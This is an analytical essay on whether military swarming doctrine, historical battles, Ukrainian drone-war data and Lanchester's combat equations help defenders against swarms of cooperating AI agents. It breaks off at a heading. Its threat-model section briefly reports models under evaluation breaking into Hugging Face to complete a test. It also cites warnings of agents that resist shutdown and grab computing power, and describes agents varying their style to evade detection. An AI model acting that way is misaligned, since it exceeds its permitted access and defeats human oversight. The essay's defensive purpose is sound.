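# Swarms of cheap AI agents as a threat: what military thinking on swarming and counter-network operations can and cannot teach

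## Swarming in military thought and what a swarm of AI agents is

Swarming is a form of attack in which many dispersed, connected units converge on a target from several directions, scatter and strike again. Military writers have studied it since the 1990s, along with how to fight a networked adversary that has no clear chain of command. More recently, security researchers have begun to use "swarm" for large numbers of AI agents (programs built on language models) that work together to break into computer systems or manipulate public discussion. Whether defenders can apply military lessons to these agents depends on how much the military idea of swarming relies on facts about human fighters.

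### From melee to swarm

The fullest statement of the idea is *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (2000), by John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND, an American research institute. It sorts the history of warfare into four forms. In the earliest, the melee, each man fights on his own and the only signals are shouts and waving arms. Massing came next, once writing, drill and signal flags let commanders hold large formations together. In manoeuvre, an army splits into several bodies that move separately and then strike one weak part of the enemy together, a method that became fully effective with radio. Each form requires more information than the one before, from the melee, which needs almost none, to swarming, the fourth form, which depends completely on fast, robust communication. Later forms also absorb earlier ones, so Arquilla and Ronfeldt expected that a swarm fighting at close quarters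 would often resemble a melee.

They define swarming as the "systematic pulsing of force and/or fire by dispersed, internetted units" to strike an adversary from all directions at once. Force means troops who close with the enemy, and fire means shots from a distance. In each pulse, units that have been waiting far apart come together on a target, strike, and scatter again before the enemy can hit them while they are concentrated. The attackers don't need to surround the enemy or destroy very much, because their main aim is to break the enemy's cohesion so that his units can no longer move or shoot as a whole.

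A force that fights this way needs many small units that can communicate and coordinate with each other at will. The units must also serve as sensors, feeding a shared picture of the whole campaign that Arquilla and Ronfeldt call "topsight", a word borrowed from the computer scientist David Gelernter. A commander with topsight knows a great deal and rarely intervenes. All of this depends on the communication network, so the network is the obvious target. Arquilla and Ronfeldt say swarming requires secure information flows, and they list jamming, electromagnetic pulses, corrupted data and the bombing of key nodes among the ways to disrupt them. Units that lose contact are small and isolated, so the enemy can destroy them one at a time. Arquilla and Ronfeldt also warn against too much connection, because units that hear everything may hesitate or chase unimportant targets.

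They did not fully settle how much command a swarm needs. Their historical examples run from Vietcong attacks that Hanoi ordered but left largely to local units, to German submarines that an admiral directed closely. They proposed centralised strategy with decentralised tactics, which their short RAND commentary *Swarming* (2003) called "command and decontrol". They doubted that a military swarm should be leaderless, because units without central strategic control might allocate their fire badly or crowd together at the wrong moment.

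All this was a proposal to the American military, and its authors acknowledged that they had little evidence for it. They had to search "far and wide" for cases from before the twentieth century, and found that hardly anyone had deliberately developed swarming as a doctrine.

### Cyberwar and netwar

Swarming completed a theory that Arquilla and Ronfeldt had been building for some years. *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993) divided information-age conflict into a military and a societal kind. They called the military kind cyberwar, in which the side that knows more, and keeps its enemy from knowing much, can beat a larger force. They meant something broader than hacking, which the word now suggests. An army could wage cyberwar with low technology under some circumstances, and they wrote that it "is about organization as much as technology".

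Netwar was the societal kind of conflict. *The Advent of Netwar (Revisited)*, a 2001 chapter by Arquilla and Ronfeldt, defines it as conflict and crime, short of traditional warfare, in which the protagonists use network forms of organisation and coordinate "often without a precise central command". The definition covers terrorists, smugglers and protest movements. Swarming was meant to be the doctrine for both kinds of conflict.

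Networks in this theory have three basic shapes. In a chain, a message passes from one contact to the next, as in a smuggling route. In a hub network, everyone must go through a central member. In an all-channel network, every member can reach every other, so ideally an enemy has no single headquarters to strike. The all-channel shape is the hardest to maintain, because it may require dense communication and because its members need a substitute for orders. Arquilla and Ronfeldt proposed shared principles, which let scattered people act as if "all of one mind". Their study of swarming added strong personal trust.

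Arquilla and Ronfeldt advised governments that "it takes networks to fight networks", meaning that police, military and intelligence agencies should connect with each other across jurisdictions while keeping their hierarchies. The record behind this advice is mixed. Of ten campaigns between 1994 and 2000 that they classed as netwars, they counted five as substantial successes and three as limited ones. In the other two, in Burma and the second Chechen war, networks faced authoritarian governments willing to use a lot of force, and neither network had won.

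### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can work towards a goal over many steps. The model only produces text. Surrounding software gives it a goal and a list of available actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message. The model writes an action, the software performs it and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes its next action. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, the budget runs out or someone stops it.

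Agents delegate by the same means. One agent can act as coordinator by splitting the goal into parts, starting other agents and writing instructions for each. Each of these agents works in its own loop and sends back reports, which the coordinator uses to assign the next tasks. Agents can also work without a coordinator by writing their findings to a shared file or message board that the others read. Any medium that carries these instructions, reports or findings is a coordination channel.

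Dividing the work among agents has practical advantages. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US Army's cyber institute, describes early experiments in which single agents built on GPT-4, now an old model, could exploit 87 per cent of a set of known software flaws when given a description of each. The same agents did poorly on flaws they had no description of. Later systems did better by splitting the job among specialised agents.

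An agent swarm is many AI agents that exchange information or divide work in pursuit of a shared or overlapping goal, with or without a human director. This coordination is essential. Scharre (2015) writes in *Unleash the Swarm*, an essay on military robots, that "a deluge is not a swarm". A thousand agents that attack one company without knowing about each other are a deluge. Bates and Quick (2025) similarly argue in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could* that the Pentagon's drone buyers have focused on hardware and neglected how the drones should work together.

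Computer scientists often define "swarm" more strictly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes systems of a few complex agents from swarms of many simple ones, whose collective behaviour goes beyond what the individuals could reason out. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) names four principles of the classical swarm: decentralisation, simplicity, emergence and scalability. Language-model agents do not fit the simplicity principle well. Unlike an ant, which can do very little alone, an agent cut off from its swarm can still write code, explore a network and choose its next step. The looser definition suits a defender, who has to deal with an attack whether or not it meets the stricter one. But findings about ants and simple robots do not automatically apply to swarms defined this loosely.

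A botnet differs from a swarm of AI agents, though both have many connected members. It is a large set of compromised computers that an operator controls remotely. Usually every machine carries out a fixed command, such as sending traffic to one address, and when the command stops working, the operator has to issue another. An agent receives a goal and works out the commands itself, so if one password fails, it can look for a different one. The members of a swarm can also all be doing different things, which makes them harder to spot. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that methods for finding coordinated accounts generally look for behaviour too similar to be independent, and that agents can vary their slang and posting rhythm to avoid detection.

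The boundary is not strict, though, since an operator could run agents on a botnet's hijacked machines. The 2026 Just Security article *When AI Runs the Operations* describes "agentic implants", small AI models on compromised computers that make tactical decisions without outside guidance. It cites a Google report that early versions are already in use.

### The threat model

The threat considered here is a swarm of agents directed at infrastructure or information systems by an operator, who may be a state, a criminal group or one person. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that an individual can deploy offensive automation with minimal infrastructure, whereas defensive automation takes extensive integration, validation and coordination within an organisation. An attack may also start without the operator ordering it. In July 2026 OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform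 for sharing AI models, to complete their test. Just Security warns of agents that drift from their objectives, acquire computing power and resist shutdown until they become a threat actor in their own right.

The targets include ports, energy providers and banks, and the software and suppliers they depend on. They also include data stores and the platforms where people talk about politics. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm more narrowly for attacks on those platforms. Its agents have persistent identities and memory, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt in real time, operate with minimal human oversight and can deploy across platforms. The researchers suggest that one adversary could run thousands of such personas. They present the resulting harms to democracy as conditional, and much of what they describe is projection.

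A swarm needs access to a capable model, either through a company's paid service or by running a downloadable one. It also needs computing power, and accounts, stolen credentials or software flaws to get in. Its agents need a channel for coordinating and enough memory to carry a plan from one step to the next. A defender, or a company that sells the model service, might be able to take away each of these.

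An attack can succeed without causing lasting damage. *Red Kraken*, by Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an exercise in which a bipartisan group from two US House committees defended American transport networks during an imagined crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing. Its attacks on West Coast ports caused disruptions of three to five days, and the attacker gained from the delay. Each side placed tokens on ten attack surfaces and won a surface by leading there by three tokens, so the exercise didn't test whether real agents could close a port. It does show why an attacker might want only a short outage at the right moment.

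Other attackers would aim to steal data unnoticed, or to persuade people that most of their neighbours hold an opinion. Saturation, when attacks arrive faster than the defence can handle them, can serve any of these aims by letting the one attack that matters get through. At the upper end of the scale, Just Security discusses agents that could run campaigns that today would take tens of experienced hackers several months and a budget of at least a million dollars.

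Who directs a swarm affects what a defender can do about it. A person may set the goal and assign each agent its tasks. A person may instead set only the goal and leave the tasks to a coordinating agent, in which case shutting down the coordinator might matter more in the short run than arresting the operator. Or the agents may organise themselves, reading each other's messages and dividing the work in a way nobody designed. Scharre assumed in 2015 that humans would ultimately direct robot swarms. Schroeder and colleagues think the distinction between directed and self-organising swarms is already blurring, since agents can adapt locally and synchronise only occasionally with a central node.

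### What "cheap swarm" takes for granted

The idea of a cheap swarm combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that agents are cheap, that greater numbers add power, and that agents can coordinate without central command.

Whether an AI agent is cheap depends on what it is compared with. Rahman and colleagues used language-model agents to run Boids, a classic simulation of flocking birds, and needed roughly 300 times the computation time of the ordinary version. That is a very expensive way to simulate birds, but an attacker will compare the agent's cost with that of a skilled human hacker. A defender cares about the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends to make it. The attacker's costs can include more than the price of running a model, because an attacker who gets caught may also lose accounts,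 servers and secret knowledge of software flaws. Low cost also matters to swarming doctrine because a commander has to treat single units as relatively expendable. Scharre observes that this makes swarming difficult with people and well suited to machines.

The claim about numbers was an assumption in the original doctrine. Arquilla and Ronfeldt imagined "pods" of 40 to 45 soldiers in ten light vehicles, with three pods to a "cluster", and estimated that ten clusters could take on an armoured division. Ten clusters have 300 vehicles and such a division has 250 to 300 tanks, so the estimate depends on their assumption that one light vehicle in a swarm would have the combat power of one tank. They asked for experiments to check this.

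There have been some experiments with software swarms. *SwarmLeak* (2026) reports that swarms trying to extract confidential information from other AI agents had no advantage over single attackers with the same computing budget. Lennart Maschmeyer, a scholar of cyber conflict, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that automation makes attacks more efficient but not necessarily more effective, partly because many rapid attempts will alert the victim. That point seems sound. He also assumes that AI is bad at creativity and deception, which is risky for defenders to rely on when models are improving so quickly.

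Netwar can do without central command, while the military version of swarming keeps someone with topsight, a view of the whole operation. Agents may find it easier than people do to work without a leader. Copies of one language model have had the same training, which gives them something like the shared outlook that human networks must build through doctrine and long acquaintance. The same training also exposes them to correlated failure, in which many units fail at once because they share a design. A trick that fools one copy may fool the rest. Although agents don't need friendship, they still need some way to tell genuine messages from forged ones.

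### Code has no geography

The main objection to applying military thinking on swarming to AI agents is that code has no geography, mass or flight time. An agent in one data centre can reach a server on another continent in a fraction of a second, while a cavalryman has to ride to the battle. On a computer network, attacking "from all directions" has no literal meaning. Agents do not tire, and an operator can start more copies within moments. Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought that supplying scattered, moving troops might be the hardest part of swarming, and most of that difficulty disappears for software. Since so much of what made swarming hard for armies doesn't apply to agents, the military ways of beating a swarm may not apply either.

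Defenders of the analogy can answer that the doctrine was always about organisation and the flow of information. On this reading, attacking from several directions means using separate routes into a system, such as a stolen password, an unpatched flaw or a careless supplier. Dispersal means spreading agents across accounts and servers so that no single block ends the attack. Arquilla and Ronfeldt's own examples of swarming included the use of FloodNet, a tool with which supporters of Mexico's Zapatista rebels bombarded government and corporate websites, and they allowed that "fire" could mean volleys of emails and faxes. By 2003 they were complaining that some military circles treated swarming as a specialty of systems driven by artificial intelligence, when they wanted it to reshape whole armed forces.

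The answer is good but limited. Arquilla and Ronfeldt acknowledged that the emails were fire only metaphorically, and the metaphor is not evidence that a flood of messages wears down its target as artillery does. Lessons about communication and shared awareness are the most likely to carry over, because they never depended much on distance. Lessons that rely on terrain, fatigue or travel time need an equivalent in software, such as a shortage of computing power or a cap on the requests a service accepts.

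Even the military advice to attack a swarm's communications applies differently to AI agents. It assumes that a small unit is weak once it is alone. That is usually true of a platoon, but an agent with a capable model and a stored copy of its instructions may keep working alone. A defender who cuts the coordination channel could then face many separate intruders instead of one coordinated attack, and would still have to find each of them.

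## Battlefield cases: how swarms won and how they were beaten

Most of the systematic evidence on whether swarming works comes from one researcher, Sean Edwards. While his RAND colleagues Arquilla and Ronfeldt were writing their proposal, he searched military history for battles in which swarms had fought. His *Swarming on the Battlefield* (2000) compares ten cases, from the horse archers who fought Alexander the Great to the Somali militia who fought American commandos in Mogadishu in 1993. His RAND dissertation, *Swarming and the Future of Warfare* (2005), extends the list to 23 cases, the latest being the battle for Baghdad in 2003.

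### How Edwards chose and coded the cases

In the first study, a battle counted as swarming if five or more units, each with some freedom to act on its own, followed a plan to converge on a target from most directions. This rule excluded the German tank campaigns of the Second World War, which surrounded many armies but began by breaking through at one point. Edwards wanted one good example of each kind of match-up, such as horse archers against unsupported infantry, and did not try to collect every swarm in history.

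How Edwards chose the battles in his dissertation affects how to read its results. He left out battles that one factor had decided in advance, such as Little Bighorn, where he thought Custer's incompetence and the number of Sioux made the outcome certain. If the same two opponents had met more than once, he tried to include a win and a loss. He also excluded robots, because they "do not have will, they do not fear".

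Edwards then recorded whether the swarm had each of three advantages. Elusiveness is the ability to avoid the enemy, through speed or hiding. Standoff is the ability to do damage while suffering less in return, usually because of longer range. Superior situational awareness means knowing more than the enemy about where both sides' units are and what they intend. He judged the outcome by its strategic effect, so Mogadishu counts as a win for the Somalis because they got the United States to leave, even though about 500 Somalis died compared with 18 Americans.

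Swarms won 14 of the 23 cases, or 61 per cent.

| Advantage | Swarm wins with it | Swarm wins without it |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 13 of 16 | 1 of 7 |
| Elusiveness | 12 of 17 | 2 of 6 |
| Standoff | 5 of 7 | 9 of 16 |
| All three | 5 of 5 | 9 of 18 |

Awareness makes the most difference. The only swarm that won without it was the Seljuk Turks' army at Manzikert in 1071, which lured the Byzantines forward with a false retreat. Standoff makes the least difference. Mounted archers fought all five battles in the bottom row, so the perfect record there may owe more to bows and horses on open ground than to swarming.

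Decentralised command seems to have made little difference. Swarms whose units largely directed themselves won seven of eleven cases, and the others won seven of twelve. The comparison is rough, because most of the self-directing swarms are modern and most of the others are ancient or medieval, but it doesn't suggest that a swarm needs a commander on the spot.

### A swarm wins: Carrhae, 53 BC

The Roman general Marcus Crassus led about 39,000 men against Parthia, an empire centred on Iran. Most of them were heavy infantry with swords and javelins. The Parthian commander, Surena, had at least 8,000 mounted archers, about 1,000 armoured lancers and some other cavalry.

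Crassus began by marching along the Euphrates, where boats could supply him and the river kept the enemy from surrounding him. A scout persuaded him to leave it and chase the Parthians across the plain. When they turned on him, the Romans formed a hollow square with their baggage in the middle. Parthian archers rode around it, shooting from a distance, and hardly had to aim because the Romans stood so close together. Spreading out would have made the Romans harder to hit, but the lancers kept threatening to charge, and only a tight formation could stop them.

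The Romans hoped the Parthians would run out of arrows until they saw camels bringing more. Crassus sent his son with 6,000 men to pin the archers down. The Parthians pretended to flee, drew the detachment away from the main army, surrounded it and destroyed it. They went on shooting at the square until dark. Most of the Romans escaped to the town of Carrhae that night and made for the hills the next day. Surena caught up and offered to talk, and Crassus died in a scuffle at the meeting. His army then fell apart, and about 5,000 men got home.

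Edwards thinks the Romans needed archers or slingers on foot, who could have shot back more steadily than mounted archers and from behind shields. The Parthians also won partly because Surena used camels to bring his archers more arrows. A square can outlast a swarm that will run out of arrows, but this one was resupplied. In much the same way, an operator with a steady supply of accounts and computing power can keep a swarm of AI agents going.

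### A swarm loses: Alexandria Eschate, 329 BC

Alexander the Great was building a fort on the Jaxartes, a river in Central Asia, when Scythian horse archers appeared on the far bank and taunted him. He crossed the river, sending slingers and foot archers ahead to cover the rest of the army. His heavy troops could not catch the Scythians in the open, and he had no river or wall to trap them against.

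Alexander used his own men as the obstacle. A cavalry force rode ahead as bait, and the Scythians circled it as usual, shooting and galloping off. Alexander then brought up light infantry to screen the advance of his best cavalry. When that cavalry charged, it caught part of the swarm between the infantry and the bait. About 1,000 Scythians died. Most escaped, but the Scythians soon asked for peace. Edwards takes this sequence from the military historian J. F. C. Fuller, who had to infer some of it from ancient accounts, so the details are uncertain.

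At about the same time, 150 miles away, another Scythian force ambushed a Macedonian column of 2,360 men that Alexander was not leading, and killed nearly all of them. Alexander marched 135 miles in three days to find the attackers, but they dispersed. So he cut off their food and horses by building a chain of hill forts and moving villagers into walled towns. This forced their leader, Spitamenes, to fight a pitched battle. He lost, and his allies cut off his head. The forts are probably the more useful lesson for a defender without a commander as good as Alexander.

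Computer defenders have a close equivalent of the bait in the honeypot, a fake server or account that no legitimate user has reason to touch. Anything that touches it is therefore suspect. Alexander's trap killed riders whom the Scythians could not quickly replace, but the operator of a trapped agent can start another copy, so a honeypot mostly gives defenders knowledge.

### What else beat swarms

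Edwards's general answer to a swarm is to take away whichever advantage it depends on. The table lists his main examples, the physical fact that made each one work, and the nearest counterpart against AI agents.

| Countermeasure | Example | Physical fact | Counterpart against agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the swarm against an obstacle | Germans trap Magyar riders against a river at Lechfeld, 955 | Horses cannot easily cross a river | Partial: a sealed-off part of a network can hold an agent, but not its operator |
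| Outrange it | Crusader crossbowmen at Arsuf, 1191 | A bow shot from the saddle has a shorter range | Weak: a defender can rarely reach the attacker's own machines |
| Leave no flank | British square at Ulundi, 1879 | Attackers must cross open ground under fire | Good: check every request, including those from inside the network |
| Fortify | Zulus fail against about 200 British soldiers at Rorke's Drift, 1879 | Walls stop people with spears | Good, until an agent finds a gap |
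| Spoil the timing | British provoke one Zulu wing into attacking early at Khambula, 1879 | Runners and hand signals are slow | Weak: agents can regroup in seconds |
| Cut off supplies | British blockhouses and barbed wire in the Second Boer War | Fighters and horses must eat | Good: agents need computing power, accounts and a model |

Of the historical cases, the Battle of the Atlantic is the closest to a fight against hidden software. German submarines spread out in a line across a convoy's expected route. The first to sight the convoy followed at a distance and reported by radio, and a headquarters on land called in the others. They attacked at night on the surface, where sonar could not detect them. Nobody at sea commanded the attack, and each captain did as he thought best. In March 1943 one pack had 40 submarines.

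The Allies beat the German submarine packs mainly by finding them. Aircraft radar could detect a surfaced submarine in the dark and force it to dive, and a submerged submarine was too slow to keep up with a convoy. The submarines could still radio each other throughout, but escort ships took bearings on the messages to help locate them. Defenders who discover an agent swarm's coordination channel may likewise gain more by reading it for a while than by cutting it.

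Cutting the channel might not achieve much. In all 23 cases, some units could not speak directly to others. The Somalis in Mogadishu had some radios, but they also gathered at the smoke of burning tyres and the sound of shooting. AI agents could take cues from the target in the same way. If one unlocks a system, the others may notice that it is open without receiving a message.

### What 23 battles cannot show

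Edwards deliberately paired victories with defeats, so the 61 per cent figure partly reflects his choices and doesn't show that swarms usually win. He also included only battles that took place, which leaves out would-be swarms that assessed a target and left without attacking. This omission matters for AI agents, which can give up and try elsewhere thousands of times.

The sample is also too small to separate one cause from another. Edwards added two variables, encirclement and simultaneous attack, to his three advantages. These five yes-or-no variables have 32 combinations, and he predicted a swarm victory in six of them. The 19 battles he used to test this covered only eight of the 32. One combination produced four wins and two losses, and he attributed the losses, both in battles for Grozny, to the Chechens' smaller numbers. He attributed two other unexpected losses to special circumstances,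 one to Alexander's genius and the other to luck. Each explanation is reasonable, but a theory that allows so many exceptions is hard to refute. Edwards calls the comparison with history "not a rigorous proof".

Hindsight may also have biased the coding. One person judged which side had the better awareness, and he already knew who had won, so he could easily have concluded that the winner knew more.

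Edwards believes that a swarm wins largely by frightening people. Soldiers attacked from behind think they cannot escape, and their unit breaks up long before the enemy has killed most of it. This doesn't hold for software, because automatic defences don't panic and will keep working when attacked from all sides. The people who run them can still panic, and an engineer who hastily shuts down a port's computers may cause the disruption the attacker wanted.

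Fifteen of the 23 swarms also fought on their own territory, where they knew the alleys or forest paths and local people helped them. A swarm of AI agents has to learn its way around somebody else's network. The defender should therefore start with better awareness, the advantage that counted most in Edwards's table. Many organisations waste this advantage because they don't know exactly which machines and accounts they have.

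### Drone waves in 2025 and 2026

Robots have since begun to fight wars, and the war in Ukraine has produced far more data than Edwards had. In September 2025 Russia launched more than 800 attack drones and decoys in one night, a record at the time, and Ukraine's air force reported stopping 747. Owl Insight's independent tally, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026), lists 6,421 long-range drones launched at Ukraine in November 2026, in waves of 96 to 707. Ukraine stopped 5,284 of them, or 82 per cent. In October it stopped more than 4,800, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*.

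Ukraine's own waves now appear to be larger. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 1,336 drones in one attack. AsiaOne's *Russia says its air defences intercept over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026) describes it as apparently Kyiv's biggest of the war. Owl Insight's tally puts the ministry's figure for the following night at 1,441. Russia doesn't publish how many drones Ukraine launches, so nobody can calculate an interception rate from these claims. ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026) reports that hundreds of drones kept the defences busy for hours and that some got through.

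Interception rates also differ by type of drone, which an average obscures. In the last full week of November, Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds and stopped 91 per cent of the other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). Jets made up nearly 60 per cent of the launches, according to a Ukrainian news summary (h.ua, 2026, *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада*). Air force data show the gap again on three successive nights around the start of December (Vivdych, 2026, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*).

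These figures mean that Russia had to launch about 11 of the slower drones, but only four or five jets, for each one that Ukraine failed to stop. Jets are therefore worth buying if each costs less than about two and a half times as much as a slower drone. This estimate is crude because the totals include decoys without a real warhead, and a drone that nobody stops can still miss its target.

### Massed drones and coordinated drones

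Most of the drones in these waves don't coordinate with each other, although journalists call the waves swarms. A Shahed generally follows a route that its crew programs before launch. Planners can time dozens of routes so that the drones arrive together from several directions, but they do all of this coordination before take-off.

Drone numbers are even larger at the front line. Russia used 8,836 kamikaze drones in 24 hours at the start of December and more than 10,000 on one day in October, according to Katola (2026), in *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*. These daily figures exceed the long-range total for all of November, so most of the drones must have been small battlefield ones. In Scharre's terms this is a deluge, with a pilot typically steering each small drone through a video link.

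Drones that do coordinate have appeared in much smaller groups. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software from a local company, Swarmer, that lets a few drones, typically three, decide among themselves when each will strike. The interception figures from Ukraine therefore show how a defence copes with large numbers of attackers, but are little guide to how it would cope with attackers that, like current AI agents, can change their plan together when one of them fails.

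### What each side pays

Price estimates for weapons in this war vary. Those widely cited in 2025 put a propeller-driven Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000, an American Patriot PAC-3 missile at about $4 million, and Ukraine's small interceptor drones at a few thousand dollars each.

If one Patriot missile destroys a $35,000 Shahed, the defender has spent about 114 times as much as the attacker, a cost-exchange ratio of 114. With a $3,000 interceptor drone, the ratio falls to about 0.09, or about 0.26 if two out of three interceptors miss. Switching to the interceptor drone therefore gives the defender the cost advantage against the same attack.

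The cost ratio between missile and drone leaves out the damage the drone would have done. A $4 million missile is worth its price if it saves a power station. Routinely firing such missiles at cheap drones is still unwise, because factories make them slowly and defenders usually run out of missiles before they run out of money. They may then have none left when ballistic missiles arrive.

This is somewhat encouraging for defenders against AI agents. If they spend a lot to stop cheap attacks, that may only be because they are using the wrong method, such as having a human analyst read every alert. Computer defence is usually limited by the attention of skilled people, and software can take over some of their work.

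### Layers, and what each one relies on

Air defence is layered because any one weapon will miss some targets and be useless against others. Ukraine used aircraft, missile units, jammers, drone units and mobile gun teams against 127 drones on the night of 5 December 2026, according to h.ua's *Росія атакувала Україну 127 безпілотниками* (2026). These defences had stopped 117 of the drones by half past seven the next morning, when the attack was still going on.

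Layered defences against drones rely on distance, since a drone has to fly past one layer to reach the next. Computer networks also have layers, such as login checks, barriers between departments and limits on what each account may do, but an intruder doesn't have to meet them in order. An agent with an administrator's stolen password may pass several at once and appear legitimate at each. Layers help most when the method that gets an intruder past one doesn't work on the next.

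Cheap interceptors have become central to Ukraine's defence. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) places their development in the context of Russia's growing use of both conventional and jet-powered drones. An interceptor relies on its target being slow enough to catch, which may partly explain why more jets get through. It also relies on the target being a single object, so that one hit ends the threat. Defenders can run AI agents that hunt for intruders, and these might well be cheap. But stopping one intruding agent achieves very little unless the defender also closes the route it used.

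**Jamming** works because a radio signal is weak by the time it reaches the drone, so a nearby transmitter can drown out a pilot's commands or the satellite signals that a Shahed uses to navigate. Both sides have responded with drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, and with drones that can finish the attack without a pilot. The equivalent against agents is to block their coordination channel or their connection to the model. This should work well against agents that depend on a remote model but poorly against those that run one locally. Agents can also send messages through web services that the victim's staff use, which few companies can block without disrupting their own work.

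**Area weapons** destroy many drones with one shot. In August 2025 the American company Epirus said that a single pulse from its microwave weapon had disabled 49 drones in a demonstration. This works because the drones are close together and have similar electronics. AI agents often share a model or a provider, though not a physical space. If a provider shuts off the accounts behind a swarm, every agent using them stops at once. Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same way, which is probably the closest thing defenders have to a microwave weapon. The swarm's operator can reduce this risk by mixing several models.

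**Decoys** can help both attackers and defenders. Russia mixes its armed drones with imitations called Parodiya, which use up the defender's attention and limited ammunition. This works when the defender cannot tell the decoys from armed drones in time. Decoys are even cheaper for AI agents to produce. A swarm could hide one serious intrusion among thousands of harmless alarms that use up analysts' time. Defenders can use honeypots to make a network look full of valuable machines that do not exist.

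**Strikes on launch sites and factories** aim to stop drones before they fly. Russia launched the December wave from Orel, Millerovo and Primorsko-Akhtarsk in Russia and from Hvardiiske in occupied Crimea. According to Owl Insight's tally, Ukraine's long-range drones mostly attack industrial and economic targets such as refineries and chemical plants, along with some military ones. Runways and factories are large, and an enemy can find them on a map. An agent swarm also depends on servers and accounts, which defenders and providers can take away. But anyone can copy a downloadable model, and removing one copy doesn't remove the others.

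### No warning, and nothing lost by failing

Every layer of air defence needs time. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at about 180 kilometres an hour, so if radar picks it up 360 kilometres away, the defenders have two hours to warn people and move their gun teams. A jet flying twice as fast leaves them one hour.

Historical swarms were slow as well. Edwards found that those relying on missiles from a distance rarely won quickly. At Dorylaeum in 1097, Turkish horse archers surrounded a Crusader force and wore it down for several hours, until a second Crusader force, which the archers had failed to notice, arrived and drove them off. The Crusaders would probably have lost if the second force had not had those hours to reach the battle.

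Even in a physical war, an attacker can sometimes strike without warning. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in trucks, had them driven close to Russian bomber bases and launched them from there, so border radar was no help. AI agents always arrive without warning, because their connections come in almost at once and look like any others.

Any time the defender has to respond comes after the agents get in, while they explore the network, gain wider access and look for their target. Defenders can lengthen this period by limiting how fast an account may copy files, or by requiring a person to approve any mass deletion. They also have to detect and respond automatically, because agents may finish before anyone has read the first alert. Help that takes several hours to arrive, as the relief force did at Dorylaeum, may come too late.

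A failed attack also costs less with agents than with drones. At $35,000 each, the 5,284 drones that Ukraine stopped in November would have cost Russia about $185 million. The true sum depends on the mix of jets and decoys, but each loss used up an engine and other parts. Air defence works partly through such losses, which can make an attack too expensive to repeat even when some drones get through. An agent that tries a password and fails has used only a little computing time. The operator can try again at once, and a defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts may face a hundred times as many.

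A company defending against AI agents has one advantage over a gunner defending against drones. When the company repairs a flaw, it shuts out every agent relying on that flaw, while the gunner must aim at each drone in turn. Ten thousand copies of the same attack are then no more dangerous than one, so numbers help the swarm only as far as its members try different attacks. Agents do this better than older automated tools. The defender must therefore learn from the first failed attempts and close the remaining ways in faster than the agents can find them.

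## Mathematical models of numbers, saturation and network damage

In a real battle numbers, surprise and skill all act at once, so even good records can't show how much numbers alone mattered. A mathematical model can, because it leaves out nearly everything else, but this also makes it poor at forecasting. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, describes how a student, Thomas Beall, reproduced 14 naval battles of the two world wars with very simple equations. Beall could do so only because he already knew which ships had fired, for how long, at what and how often they hit. Without such facts, Hughes says, any combat model has no predictive power. A model can still show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, and several assumptions that hold for soldiers and warships don't hold for AI agents.

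### Lanchester's two laws

The best-known model of numbers in combat comes from *Aircraft in Warfare* by the English engineer Lanchester (1916), which begins by comparing swords with guns. In a sword fight, each man faces one opponent, so an army with twice as many men still strikes only about as many blows as its enemy. With guns, the whole larger force can fire at the smaller one.

Suppose that B Blue soldiers face R Red ones, that each Red soldier puts c Blues out of action per minute, and that each Blue soldier does the same to k Reds. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

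dB/dt = −cR  and  dR/dt = −kB

Dividing one equation by the other gives kB dB = cR dR, and integrating that gives:

kB² − cR² = constant

Each side's strength is therefore its quality (k or c) times the square of its numbers, and the side that starts with more strength will have soldiers left when the other has none. Under this square law, doubling a force strengthens it as much as quadrupling the quality of each soldier. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets, so each of its soldiers lasts longer.

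In one of Lanchester's examples, 1,000 Blues fight 1,000 equally good Reds who arrive in two separate halves. The Blues destroy both halves and have 707 men left. In another, one machine-gunner can do as much damage as 16 riflemen. Under the square law, replacing 1,000 riflemen takes 250 gunners, not the 63 you get by dividing by 16, because the enemy has only a quarter as many men to aim at and so kills each gunner four times as fast.

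The advantage disappears when soldiers fire into an area without aiming at anyone in particular. A crowded area then yields more hits per shot, so a force's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dB/dt = −cRB  and  dR/dt = −kBR

Dividing these gives k dB = c dR, so kB − cR is constant and strength is quality times numbers. Under this linear law, doubling a force's numbers adds only as much strength as doubling its quality. Lanchester reasoned that 100 machine-gunners should beat 1,200 riflemen at long range, where both sides fire at an area. He concluded that the riflemen should charge, since even if half of them die on the way, the remaining 600 will win once everyone can aim and numbers count for more.

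### How well the laws fit

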